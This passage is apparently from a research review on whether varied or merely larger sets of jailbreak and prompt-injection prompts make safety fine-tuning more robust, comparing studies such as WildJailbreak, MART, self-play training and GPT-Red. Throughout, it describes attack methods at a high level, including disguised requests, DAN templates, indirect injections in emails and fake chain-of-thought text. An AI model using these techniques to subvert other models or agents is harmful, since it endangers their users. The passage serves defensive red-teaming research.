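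The samples were equal in size, but their safe answers came from different sources. For four of the six rival collections, GPT-4o mini wrote the answers using TRIDENT's template, which instructs it to identify the harm, cite an ethical or legal principle and offer constructive help. The other two, HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, kept their own answers. Training on these two gave the least protection, and HH-RLHF raised the attack success rate on one test from 44% to 46%. Their poor results may come from the answers rather than from a lack of variety in the prompts.

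The attacks also differed greatly in how often they worked. Before fine-tuning, prompts from AART, AttaQ, HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF succeeded 18% of the time, while prompts from TRIDENT-Edge succeeded 85% of the time. At those rates, a sample of 3,000 prompts would contain about 540 working attacks from the first group or 2,550 from TRIDENT-Edge. Because TRIDENT-Edge's prompts were both more varied and more successful, one might have expected it to have a larger lead on the unrelated tests.

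The target model may be one reason it didn't. Wu and colleagues describe the original model as unaligned and say that it often gave irrelevant answers or just repeated the question. An attack could therefore fail without the model recognising the harm, so the model could still have learned something from failed prompts, unlike the safety-trained targets in the earlier cross-attack tests.

By Wu and colleagues' own count, WildBreak had a range of tactics comparable to that of TRIDENT-Edge, so comparing the two best sets doesn't test variety against repetition. TRIDENT-Edge had a clearer advantage over WildBreak on Gemma 7B, where attacks from StrongReject succeeded 18% of the time after training on TRIDENT-Edge and 49% after training on WildBreak. On Mistral 7B the figures were 8% and 15%. These results favor TRIDENT-Edge more than the main comparison does, but they don't show which of its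 features made the difference.

### Wording, intent and tactic separately

Wu and colleagues also tried to vary one dimension at a time, which tests the effect of diversity more directly. To reduce variety in wording, they made two versions of TRIDENT-Core. For one, a language model rewrote the requests in simpler vocabulary while keeping the malicious intent. For the other, they selected requests that shared a lot of wording. They then fine-tuned on 3,000 examples from each version and 3,000 from the original.

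Across seven tests, attacks succeeded an average of 26.9% of the time on the untuned model, about 19% after training on either of the reduced sets, and 12.3% after training on the original set. Training on the original set gave the lowest attack success rate on every test. One test used prompts from TRIDENT-Core, but leaving it out hardly changes the averages.

This is good evidence that varied wording helps, and it fits the shortcut argument. The simplified set is more informative than the set selected for similar wording, because it should contain the same kinds of request as the original, whereas the latter's requests probably also share topics. But simpler requests may have been less effective attacks, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often the requests in either reduced set worked on the target.

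For intent, they compared a set of requests from only two categories, violent and non-violent crime, with a set from all fourteen. They kept the requests in both sets between 20 and 50 tokens long to limit differences in wording. Both sets made the model safer across all the categories, so the narrow set's benefit clearly extended to some degree beyond the two it covered. The narrow set did somewhat better on its own two categories and worse on the others, as one would expect if covering more categories leaves fewer examples of each.

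However, even the narrow set was fairly broad. Its two categories include murder, kidnapping, fraud, forgery, smuggling and insider trading. When Wu and colleagues mapped the requests by meaning, these two categories were spread across the map, while the other twelve formed separate clusters. A set confined to one subject, like a collapsed attack set, would probably have left larger gaps. The results appear only in a chart, and all the test prompts came from TRIDENT-Core, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

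The comparison of tactics gave the largest difference, though the mixed set also contained more potent attacks. Attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time on average after training on mixed tactics, compared with 19.9% after training on ReNeLLM rewrites alone and 23.9% after training on past-tense attacks alone. The advantage over ReNeLLM was only 6 points on DAN prompts and 5 points on JailbreakV, a collection of jailbreaks from other sources, and about a fifth of those attacks still worked after training on the mixed set.

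## More kinds of attack or simply more examples

Most of the comparisons so far used about the same number of attack prompts for every model. But near-copies add little information, so a varied set of the same size is effectively larger. Its advantage could come from covering more kinds of attack or just from having more distinct examples.

### How many prompts a set really contains

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household. Members of a household tend to give similar answers, so 1,000 interviews in 250 households are less informative than 1,000 interviews in 1,000 households. The usual correction is

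effective size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of interviews, *m* is the number in each household and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same household.

If we treat prompts as interviews and clusters of similar prompts as households, 1,024 near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 have an effective size of about 1.1. Kwon and colleagues' GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet sets had 962 and 976 working prompts. If each set's working prompts were divided evenly among its unique attacks, with the same correlation of 0.9 within each cluster, the effective sizes would be about 20 and 147.

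These figures are only a rough guide, because the correlation is a guess and the formula is meant for estimating averages, which is not what fine-tuning does. A set with a tiny effective size can still protect fairly well, as Yun and colleagues found with near-copies of a question about network access.

A longer search doesn't necessarily find more kinds of attack. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a search for weaknesses in AI agents found 10 attacks at first and 54 when scaled up, but all belonged to the same four types.

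An attack set can also have a large effective size but cover few kinds of attack. If a thousand people each wrote their own role-play attack, few of the prompts would be near-copies, but they would all be the same kind of attack. Collapsed attack sets have a small effective size and cover few kinds, so comparing them with varied sets can't show which of the two matters.

### A grid of sizes and kinds

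Separating the two explanations requires varying the number of distinct attack prompts and the number of kinds of attack independently. The experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the target model for each combination, then tests every copy on new prompts of every kind. All the attack prompts should have worked on the target model before fine-tuning, and every combination should use the same refusals.

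The experimenter also has to decide how long to train. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the training data from 100 to 63,094 examples under a fixed training recipe, so the model was also updated more times on the larger sets. Fixing the number of updates would instead mean fewer passes over the larger sets, so ideally the experimenter would run the grid both ways.

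The table shows the defence rate under three hypotheses, averaged over ten equally common kinds of attack. The numbers are invented, and only the patterns matter. If only the size of the attack set matters, the model gets halfway to full protection after 200 examples of any kind. If only the kinds matter, the rates come from the coverage model with 60% spillover. The last column combines the two, so each kind needs 200 examples of its own to get halfway.

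| Distinct examples | Kinds | Only size matters | Only kinds matter | Each kind needs its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50% | 64% | 32% |
| 200 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 83% | 64% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 98% | 64% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 98% | 100% | 83% |

The most informative cell is the one with 10,000 distinct examples of a single kind. If only size matters, the model trained on them should do as well as any other. If kinds matter, its defence rate should level off well below the rate for ten kinds. In the last column, the narrow set is better at 200 and 1,000 examples but worse at 10,000, so an experiment at one size could give the wrong answer for another.

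If spillover is close to 100%, or if the model learns to refuse everything, every cell will have a high defence rate and the grid will show little.

### The first few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied only the number of safety examples. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, paired with safe answers from GPT-3.5, to 20,000 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. All the tests used plain requests, so they don't show how many examples a model needs to resist jailbreaks.

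A smaller experiment in the same paper compared three training sets: questions, such as how to break into a house; instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one; and an equal mix of the two. Models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained only on instructions. The mixed set protected about as well as the instructions alone, so for this simple change in the form of the request, including some instructions mattered more than including as many as possible.

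Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which safety examples best prevent this, varying both the number and breadth of examples taken from Bianchi and colleagues' set. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They tried several ways of choosing the safety examples, including picking at random, drawing equally from each category of harm, and picking the most typical examples in each category, meaning those whose sentence embeddings were closest to the category's average.

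The table gives the attack success rate on prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, that had been strengthened with attack methods.

| Safety examples | Random | Balanced categories | Most typical in each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 28.6% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 11.8% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
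| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 8.7% |

The number of examples clearly had a larger effect than balancing the categories. Increasing the number of random examples from 50 to 350 lowered the rate by 40 points, but increasing it from 350 to 1,000 lowered it by only 3 more. Pham and colleagues emphasise the result at 150 examples, where balancing the categories lowered the rate by 4 points. Judging by the random column, adding about 30 random examples would have lowered it by the same amount. By 350 examples, adding more had begun to help less, and balancing made almost no difference.

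The last column shows a more surprising result. Typical examples beat random ones by 10 points at 100 examples but did slightly worse at every size from 250 up. Examples close to a category's average are also close to one another, so choosing them reduces variety within each category. The result looks like the reversal in the last column of the predicted grid, where a narrower set does better at first but falls behind a wider one later. However, each figure for typical examples comes from a single run, and the later gaps are under 2 points.

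The type of answer also mattered. In tests with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests protected better than safe answers that went along with a harmful request. Restricting the balanced set to these refusals lowered the attack success rate at 150 examples from 23.4% to 20.4%. If the mix of answers varied across a grid, researchers could easily mistake this effect for an effect of breadth.

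Random selection already produces a fairly broad set here, because Bianchi and colleagues drew their examples from a large collection of human attacks. The experiment therefore compares a broad set with a slightly broader one, and we can't tell from it how a set covering just one category would have done.

### Sixty thousand examples of the wrong kind

Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, described in *WildTeaming at Scale*, that does include narrower sets. They used GPT-4 to extract about 105,000 jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots, then grouped these into 5,700 distinct clusters. Language models then disguised plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains plain and disguised prompts, and both groups include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

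In the experiment most like the grid, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 150,000 general examples plus 2,000 to 60,000 from WildJailbreak. The added examples were all plain, all disguised or an even mix of the two. The table gives attack success rates for the smallest and largest sets on plain HarmBench requests, new WildJailbreak prompts and DAN templates.

| Added examples | Plain requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
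|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 plain | 7.5% | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| 60,000 plain | 0.6% | 57.0% | 46.3% |
| 2,000 disguised | 32.1% | 10.8% | 42.0% |
| 60,000 disguised | 15.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 mixed | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% |
| 60,000 mixed | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Training on many plain examples protected the model far less than training on a small mixed set. The model trained on 60,000 plain examples still let through 57.0% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 9.5% for the one trained on 2,000 mixed examples, only about 500 of which were disguised harmful requests. The plain requests covered 13 categories of risk, so variety of topic didn't make up for the lack of disguised requests.

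The comparison also has better controls than most. Jiang and colleagues made the disguised harmful prompts from the plain ones and paired both with the same refusals. The untuned model complied with about 69% of the plain test prompts and 73% of the disguised ones, so a large difference in potency is unlikely to explain the result. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't match the success rates of the training prompts.

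At 2,000 examples, the mixed set protected about as well against plain attacks as the plain set did, and about as well against disguised attacks as the disguised set did, even though it had half as many prompts of each kind. This is evidence against the idea that including more kinds of attack leaves too few examples of each, at least with two kinds and 500 harmful examples of each.

Spillover also grew with the number of training examples. Training on 2,000 plain examples blocked 12% of the WildJailbreak attacks that had previously worked, and training on 60,000 blocked 21%. Training on disguised examples blocked 54% of previously successful plain requests at 2,000 examples and 77% at 60,000. The coverage model therefore simplifies by treating spillover as fixed. But even 60,000 plain examples gave much less protection against disguised attacks than a small number of disguised examples did.

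How soon adding more examples stops helping much depends on the attacks used for testing. On new WildJailbreak attacks, the first 2,000 mixed examples brought 63 of the 70 points of improvement. On DAN attacks, which resemble the training data less, the attack success rate fell from 33.7% at 2,000 examples to 12.3% at 40,000, and was about 14% at larger sizes. The rate was also 14.0% for a separate model trained on 200,000 examples, with twice as much general data. A developer who tested only on attacks like those in the training set might stop collecting examples too early.

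Adding plain examples to disguised ones didn't help at 40,000 to 60,000 examples, where the DAN results had flattened. Models trained on the disguised set let through 9% to 11% of DAN attacks, and those trained on the mixed set let through 12% to 14%. That is a difference of 6 to 14 of the 300 test prompts, so it may be noise. At 2,000 examples, the mixed set had been 8 points better.

The experiment has no disguised set that uses only one tactic. Even the smallest disguised set probably contained a wide range of tactics, since each prompt combined several at random. The closest substitute is a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on DAN prompts alone. Attacks on this model succeeded 27.3% of the time with DAN templates and 68.3% with WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 66.0% and 71.0% for the model without safety data. Training on the full WildJailbreak mix gave better protection against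 DAN attacks than training on DAN prompts did. This result favours breadth, but the two training sets weren't matched.

### From one attack style to twelve

The study closest to the full grid suggests the opposite. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) combined 2,949 harmful requests with about 20 attack styles to make the Egida dataset. They trained on six broad topics and about half of the styles. They tested on three other topics, such as illegal weapons, and other styles, including DAN, so models had to handle an unfamiliar topic and an unfamiliar style at once.

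Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models with direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a prompt with a good and a bad answer and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. The bad answers were the target model's own unsafe replies, so every training prompt had worked on that target. The good answers always came from the same two outside models. This kept both the success rate and the source of the safe answers constant, as the grid requires.

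They varied the number of examples along with either the number of attack styles (1 to 12) or the number of topics (1 to 6). More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety helps but "is not fundamental", and contrast this with Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that robust training may need several kinds of attack.

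Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 examples, while Qwen 2.5 7B improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Training on all the available data lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 points, depending on the model and the test. Model family also mattered a lot, since Llama 3.1 8B was safer after 1,000 examples than the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B.

This is the best evidence against breadth, but two problems weaken it. First, the larger sets probably meant longer training. With the small models' batch size of eight, one pass through 500 examples takes about 63 updates, while one pass through 4,000 takes 500. Some of the apparent effect of volume could therefore come from longer training, especially as the learning rate was very low.

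The other problem is that the most informative part of the grid has little data. Each target had between 2,153 and 6,410 working prompts, or about 180 to 530 per style if spread evenly over the 12 styles. Some styles surely worked more often than others, but few could have supplied thousands of examples. The experiment is therefore better at showing that variety does little for small sets than at showing how much a model could gain from more examples of a single style.

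The contrast with WildJailbreak probably has more to do with the models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started with chat models that already had extensive safety training, while Jiang and colleagues started with a base model and removed refusals from its general training data. A model already trained to refuse may need only a little more training, which examples of almost any style could provide, while a model learning to refuse from scratch needs examples of disguised harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues repaired damaged models with a single refusal, which fits this explanation.

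A plain request and a disguised one differ more than two jailbreak templates do, since both templates put a harmful request inside a scenario or an odd format. Training on one template may teach a model to recognize the harmful request in the others, so twelve templates might be closer to one kind of attack than to twelve.

### Breadth at a fixed size

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal states to study what counts as a kind of attack. The researchers collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the internal state of Mistral 7B Instruct as it finished processing each one. Prompts from supposedly different families of attack often produced similar states, so a set that looks varied to a person may be repetitive for the model.

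They then built attack sets of 50 to 100 prompts, either by picking prompts at random or by repeatedly picking the prompt whose internal state was farthest from those of all the prompts already chosen. The harmless training data stayed the same. The table shows how many of 2,000 attacks each fine-tuned model explicitly refused, on WildJailbreak and on a benchmark that combines several attack skills in each prompt.

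| Attack prompts | WildJailbreak, random | WildJailbreak, spread out | Combined skills, random | Combined skills, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 141 | 169 | 174 |
| 60 | 376 | 388 | 363 | 382 |
| 70 | 379 | 402 | 515 | 540 |
| 80 | 402 | 437 | 660 | 690 |
| 90 | 437 | 452 | 795 | 824 |
| 100 | 461 | 498 | 905 | 940 |

The spread-out sets did better at every size on both tests. If the method made no difference, the spread-out sets would do better in all six comparisons on a given test only about once in 64 tries. But the benefit was small. At 100 prompts, it was under 2 percentage points on either test, while doubling a random set from 50 to 100 added 17 points on WildJailbreak and 37 on the combined-skills test. On WildJailbreak, 80 spread-out prompts did exactly as well as 90 random ones, and on the combined-skills test the advantage at 80 was equivalent to only about two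 extra prompts.

Results were still clearly improving as the sets grew to 100 prompts, so they provide little evidence about the effect of breadth in larger sets. The random sets were also fairly broad, since they came from 32 papers. Kang, Dabas and colleagues conclude that choosing prompts to cover the model's internal states works better than choosing them for textual diversity, but they compared their method with random selection, not with a set chosen for varied text.

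The combined-skills benchmark comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), in which Dabas and colleagues break jailbreaks down into a dictionary of reusable skills. Kang, Dabas and colleagues found that adding prompts to sets this small helped far more than choosing prompts for coverage. Their results don't support the idea, which follows from the dictionary approach, that covering those skills could matter more than the amount of data, at least for sets of this size.

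With a different kind of defence, the benefit of a larger training set can level off much sooner. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken some of its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. The researchers trained the defence on equal numbers of plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, then tested it on nine types of attack, six of which weren't in the training data.

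Adding more examples helped little after the first 15. With 15 harmful prompts, the share of attacks that the chat model OpenChat-3.5 rejected rose from 43% to 92%, and with 60 it reached 97%. Llama 3.1 rejected more than 99% with 15. The method adjusts only about ten thousand numbers, which may leave little room to memorise the wording of particular attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the model, so these results may not carry over to it. The mix of attacks was the same at both sizes, so the experiment doesn't show how a narrower set would have done.

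The most tightly controlled comparison is in *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a detector that reads another model's written reasoning for signs of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. The single-source versions of the detector trained on 2,000 reasoning traces from one language model, and the mixed version trained on 1,000 traces from each of two. The training sets had the same mix of attack types, topics, labels and lengths, and the training schedules were identical. On traces from a third language model, the mixed version scored 2.5 to 4 points higher than the better single-source version, depending on the measure. On traces from the sources seen in training, it scored 1.3 to 3.5 points lower than the version trained only on that source.

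At equal size, a broader training set made the detector somewhat less accurate on familiar sources but more accurate on an unfamiliar one. That is worthwhile for a defender who doesn't know where the next attack will come from. Still, the gain is modest, and recognising another model's writing is a different problem from recognising a new kind of jailbreak.

Two other results suggest a benefit, though neither isolates the effect of varying the attack prompts given to a target model. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models through Efficient Diverse Response Sampling* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a model with its own harmful answers as examples of what to avoid. Answers from ordinary sampling cut the attack success rate from 75% to 36%, and a more varied selection cut it to 24%. The paper credits broader coverage of the model's failures, but the varied selection may also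 have contained more harmful answers. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), where attackers and defenders train against each other on code security, removing the parts that keep the attackers varied reduced their coverage from 5.4 to 3.2 of six kinds of strategy but lowered performance by only 1.2 points.

### Diversity as a premise

Some researchers assume an answer to this question without testing it. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections on the premise that the variety of attacks matters more than the amount of data. They capped each data source at 8,000 examples and set minimum quotas for attacks such as role-play and multilingual prompts. But they didn't train a version on an equally large, less varied set, so the results can't confirm the premise.

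When Neves and colleagues removed datasets with restrictive licences from their detector's training data, its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by about 0.16. Training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. They attribute the loss to missing variety. The small recovery suggests that too few updates wasn't the main problem, but removing datasets can reduce both the amount of data and its variety, and either could explain the drop.

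Another step in the same history suggests the opposite. When the team added four datasets chosen for their varied attacks, F1 on the team's own test fell from 0.87 to 0.74. That test has only 50 items, so a handful of answers could account for much of the change.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that varied prompts may achieve little because the refusals paired with them are almost identical. It includes no experiment that varies the prompts and the refusals separately. Adding the variety of refusals as a third axis of the grid would test the argument.

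## Attackers that keep changing during training, up to production models

A target can train alongside an attacker that keeps changing, instead of learning from a fixed attack set. Active Attacks does this by starting a new attacker after each round of fine-tuning, while other methods keep training the same one. Even if that attacker relies on one trick at a time, its attacks become varied over the course of training, provided it switches tricks whenever the target learns to resist. In the coverage model, an attacker that switched to a new kind of attack in each of ten rounds would cover all ten kinds.

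The target also has to retain the defenses it learned earlier. If new training weakens them, as it did in Dai and colleagues' image classifiers, the attacker can reuse an earlier attack, and training may repeat the same cycle of attacks and defenses.

### Four rounds of attack and repair

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this loop for a chat model. The attacker and the target both started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and people wrote about 1,700 prompts to seed the attacker. In each round, the attacker writes prompts similar to those that worked in the previous round, and the target answers them. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers train the next attacker, and answers that score well on both measures train the next target.

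The table shows how often the target gave an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model. SafeEval comes from the same human-written collection as the attacker's starting prompts, and Anthropic Harmless is a separate collection.

| Round | Attacker's new prompts | SafeEval | Anthropic Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.4% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 29.7% | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
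| 3 | 20.3% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 4.8% | 6.9% |

In the second round, the target answered about 10% of the fixed test prompts unsafely but 32% of the attacker's new ones. A developer using only the fixed tests would have missed most of the remaining weakness. The safety reward model that scored the answers had also helped select the training data, so its scores may overstate the improvement. Human raters found a smaller improvement on SafeEval, from 17.2% unsafe answers before training to 8.0% after four rounds.

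Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because so few of the attacker's prompts still worked that they could hardly collect enough data for a fifth. They suggest bringing in other attack methods or human attackers at that point. A loop like this can evidently stall because the attacker stops finding new prompts that work, even though the target still has weaknesses.

The experiment also included an attacker whose weights never changed. Its prompts drew the fewest unsafe answers, and the target trained on them ended up the least safe. GCG's strings of odd tokens worked best in the first round but lost much of their effect after one round of fine-tuning, and training on them improved the SafeEval results only modestly. Targets were safer when the attacker learned, but learning made the attacker stronger as well as more changeable, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

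### One model playing both sides

MART updates the attacker and target models only between rounds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles and updates it continuously. As the attacker, the model rewrites a plain request to disguise it, then answers the disguised version as the target. It reasons privately before responding in either role, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, decides which role wins. Half of the requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it gets the target to refuse one of those.

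A result from game theory motivates the method. If a reward model gives harmful answers a negative score, good answers a positive one and plain refusals 0, then no prompt draws a harmful answer at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The target can always get 0 by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the average below 0, so the two sides wouldn't be at equilibrium.

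The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, the reward model judges correctly, and the attacker would find any prompt that works. If the attacker has narrowed to one type of attack, training can appear to have reached equilibrium while other weaknesses remain.

Self-play kept the attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed target and found that the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by sentence embeddings. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks on the fixed target, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. They estimated the effective number of tactics at 1.9 against the fixed target and 4.6 in self-play, which is still a small share of the 35.

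To test whether the target benefited, copies of Qwen2.5 14B were trained by reinforcement learning, either on fixed prompts or through self-play. The table gives attack success rates on four collections of disguised harmful requests. The models in the last two rows were also trained on ordinary conversations, which helps them stay good at conversation.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Mean |
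|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 31.5% |
| Fixed prompts | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 10.3% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| Fixed prompts + conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 20.4% |
| Self-play + conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 15.6% |

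Self-play halved the attacks' average success rate compared with training on fixed prompts. When both versions included conversations, the reduction was about a quarter. The model trained on fixed prompts had quickly become almost perfectly harmless on those prompts, so its weakness showed only on outside tests.

The comparison is uneven, however. Self-play produced about 50% more training samples. The harmful requests that Liu and colleagues sampled for reinforcement learning were also plain, and the self-play attacker then disguised them. If the other model trained on them unchanged, its training included no disguised requests, and Jiang and colleagues' experiments with WildJailbreak showed how much that can matter.

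The version without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all, behind even the attacker that faced a fixed target. Yet it protected the target almost as well as full self-play, with an average attack success rate of 11.7% compared with 10.3%. Self-play apparently can help without attacks that are very varied by the usual measures. It may matter more that each attack exploits a weakness the target has at that moment. But private reasoning also affects how the target answers, so the two versions differ in more than the variety of their attacks.

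Liu and colleagues then tested the version with conversations against attackers that adapt to the finished model. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. The self-play attacker had used only single-message attacks, so the target was not trained against attacks spread over longer conversations.

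### GPT-Red and a population of targets

OpenAI has applied self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. OpenAI announced the attacker in July 2026 and keeps it for internal use. It mainly writes prompt injections, including indirect ones hidden in material that an agent reads and direct ones, where a user writes a message to override instructions from the developer or the system.

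Each training episode goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a target model, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as an email or a search result.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the target, sees how it responds and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
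4. The target continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns reward if it resists and completes the original task.

Because of the last step, a target that stopped work whenever it saw anything suspicious would earn no reward for an injection task, so a general habit of refusing can't easily explain improvements here. The target could still learn a different crude habit, such as ignoring every instruction in a document, including legitimate ones.

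In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues countered this by training it against many targets, especially ones that resist different types of attack. For example, suppose attack A works 90% of the time on one model and 10% on another, while attack B does the reverse. An attacker that faces only the first model should always use A. If it faces both models equally often, it succeeds 50% of the time by always using A, but 90% of the time by matching the attack to the model.

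An experiment by Wallace and colleagues supports this account. They trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

A population of targets rewards a different kind of variety than a novelty bonus does. The attacker has to vary its attacks between targets, but it could still repeat the same attack each time it meets the same target. Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse even within one task, based on reading them.

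Letting the targets learn also helped. When the targets stayed fixed, the attackers did well against the models they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to collapse. In self-play, later versions of the attacker beat nearly every version of the target more often than earlier ones did, which is a good sign that training wasn't just cycling through the same strategies.

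The closest thing to a controlled experiment on how attackers affect their targets compares three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that can test its drafts on the target, and a model that learns through self-play. The targets that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust against direct injections. This agrees with MART and with Liu and colleagues' results. But the learning attacker was probably both stronger and more varied than the frozen ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of strength and variety.

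### What GPT-5.6 withstood

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a production model released in 2026. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs programs. Across these tests, the defence rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

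This test is harder than one using new prompts of average strength from the same generator. Training on weak attacks evidently helped the model resist stronger ones and attacks in unfamiliar settings. But GPT-Red generated both the training and test attacks, and holding out coding tasks changes the setting more than the style of attack. The split may also slightly exaggerate the result, because some attacks would have reached the stronger half through lucky trials and would succeed less often on a retest even if the model hadn't changed.

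The most dramatic improvement was against fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's reasoning so that the model mistakes it for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red discovered this type of attack during training, so GPT-5.6 had probably trained on prompts similar to those in the test. The result shows that training can fix a serious known weakness, but it is weaker evidence about unknown ones. The two models are also several releases apart and differ in much more than their attack data. GPT-5.5, released four months before GPT-5.6, is a closer comparison. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of GPT-5.6, failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections.

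Other tests used scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with several AI companies and government institutes. GPT-Red wasn't trained on these scenarios. It found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had, but succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success.

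Replaying old attacks is a static test, since the competitors could not revise them against GPT-5.6. The test with GPT-Red is adaptive, but GPT-5.6 had been trained with GPT-Red's attacks. Neither test shows how GPT-5.6 would fare against a strong attacker that uses different methods.

These results also don't show how much variety contributed. Wallace and colleagues credit three things they scaled up together: the attacker's chance to refine its attacks, the amount of self-play training, and the range of training tasks. OpenAI had also been adding attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, so successive models faced stronger attackers as well as more varied ones. Researchers could build a better test on the early single-target experiments by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the collapsed attacker's prompts and another on equally successful prompts from an attacker that had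 faced many targets. Wallace and colleagues compare the attackers from such runs, but not models trained on their attacks.

Most of these tests also concern prompt injection, where the model should carry on with its task, unlike most of the earlier experiments, which concern harmful requests it should refuse. GPT-Red trained on harmful requests too, but less than on prompt injection, and it also trained less on images and multi-turn conversations.

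### Defences that passed fixed tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers gave their attackers feedback from each defence and plenty of computing power to revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the twelve defences are models that developers trained on attack prompts, expecting a diverse set to protect against unseen attacks. Meta SecAlign had stopped 98% of attacks on a fixed benchmark of prompt injections, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against harmful requests, failed on every HarmBench request. StruQ, another defence against injections, failed in every case tested.

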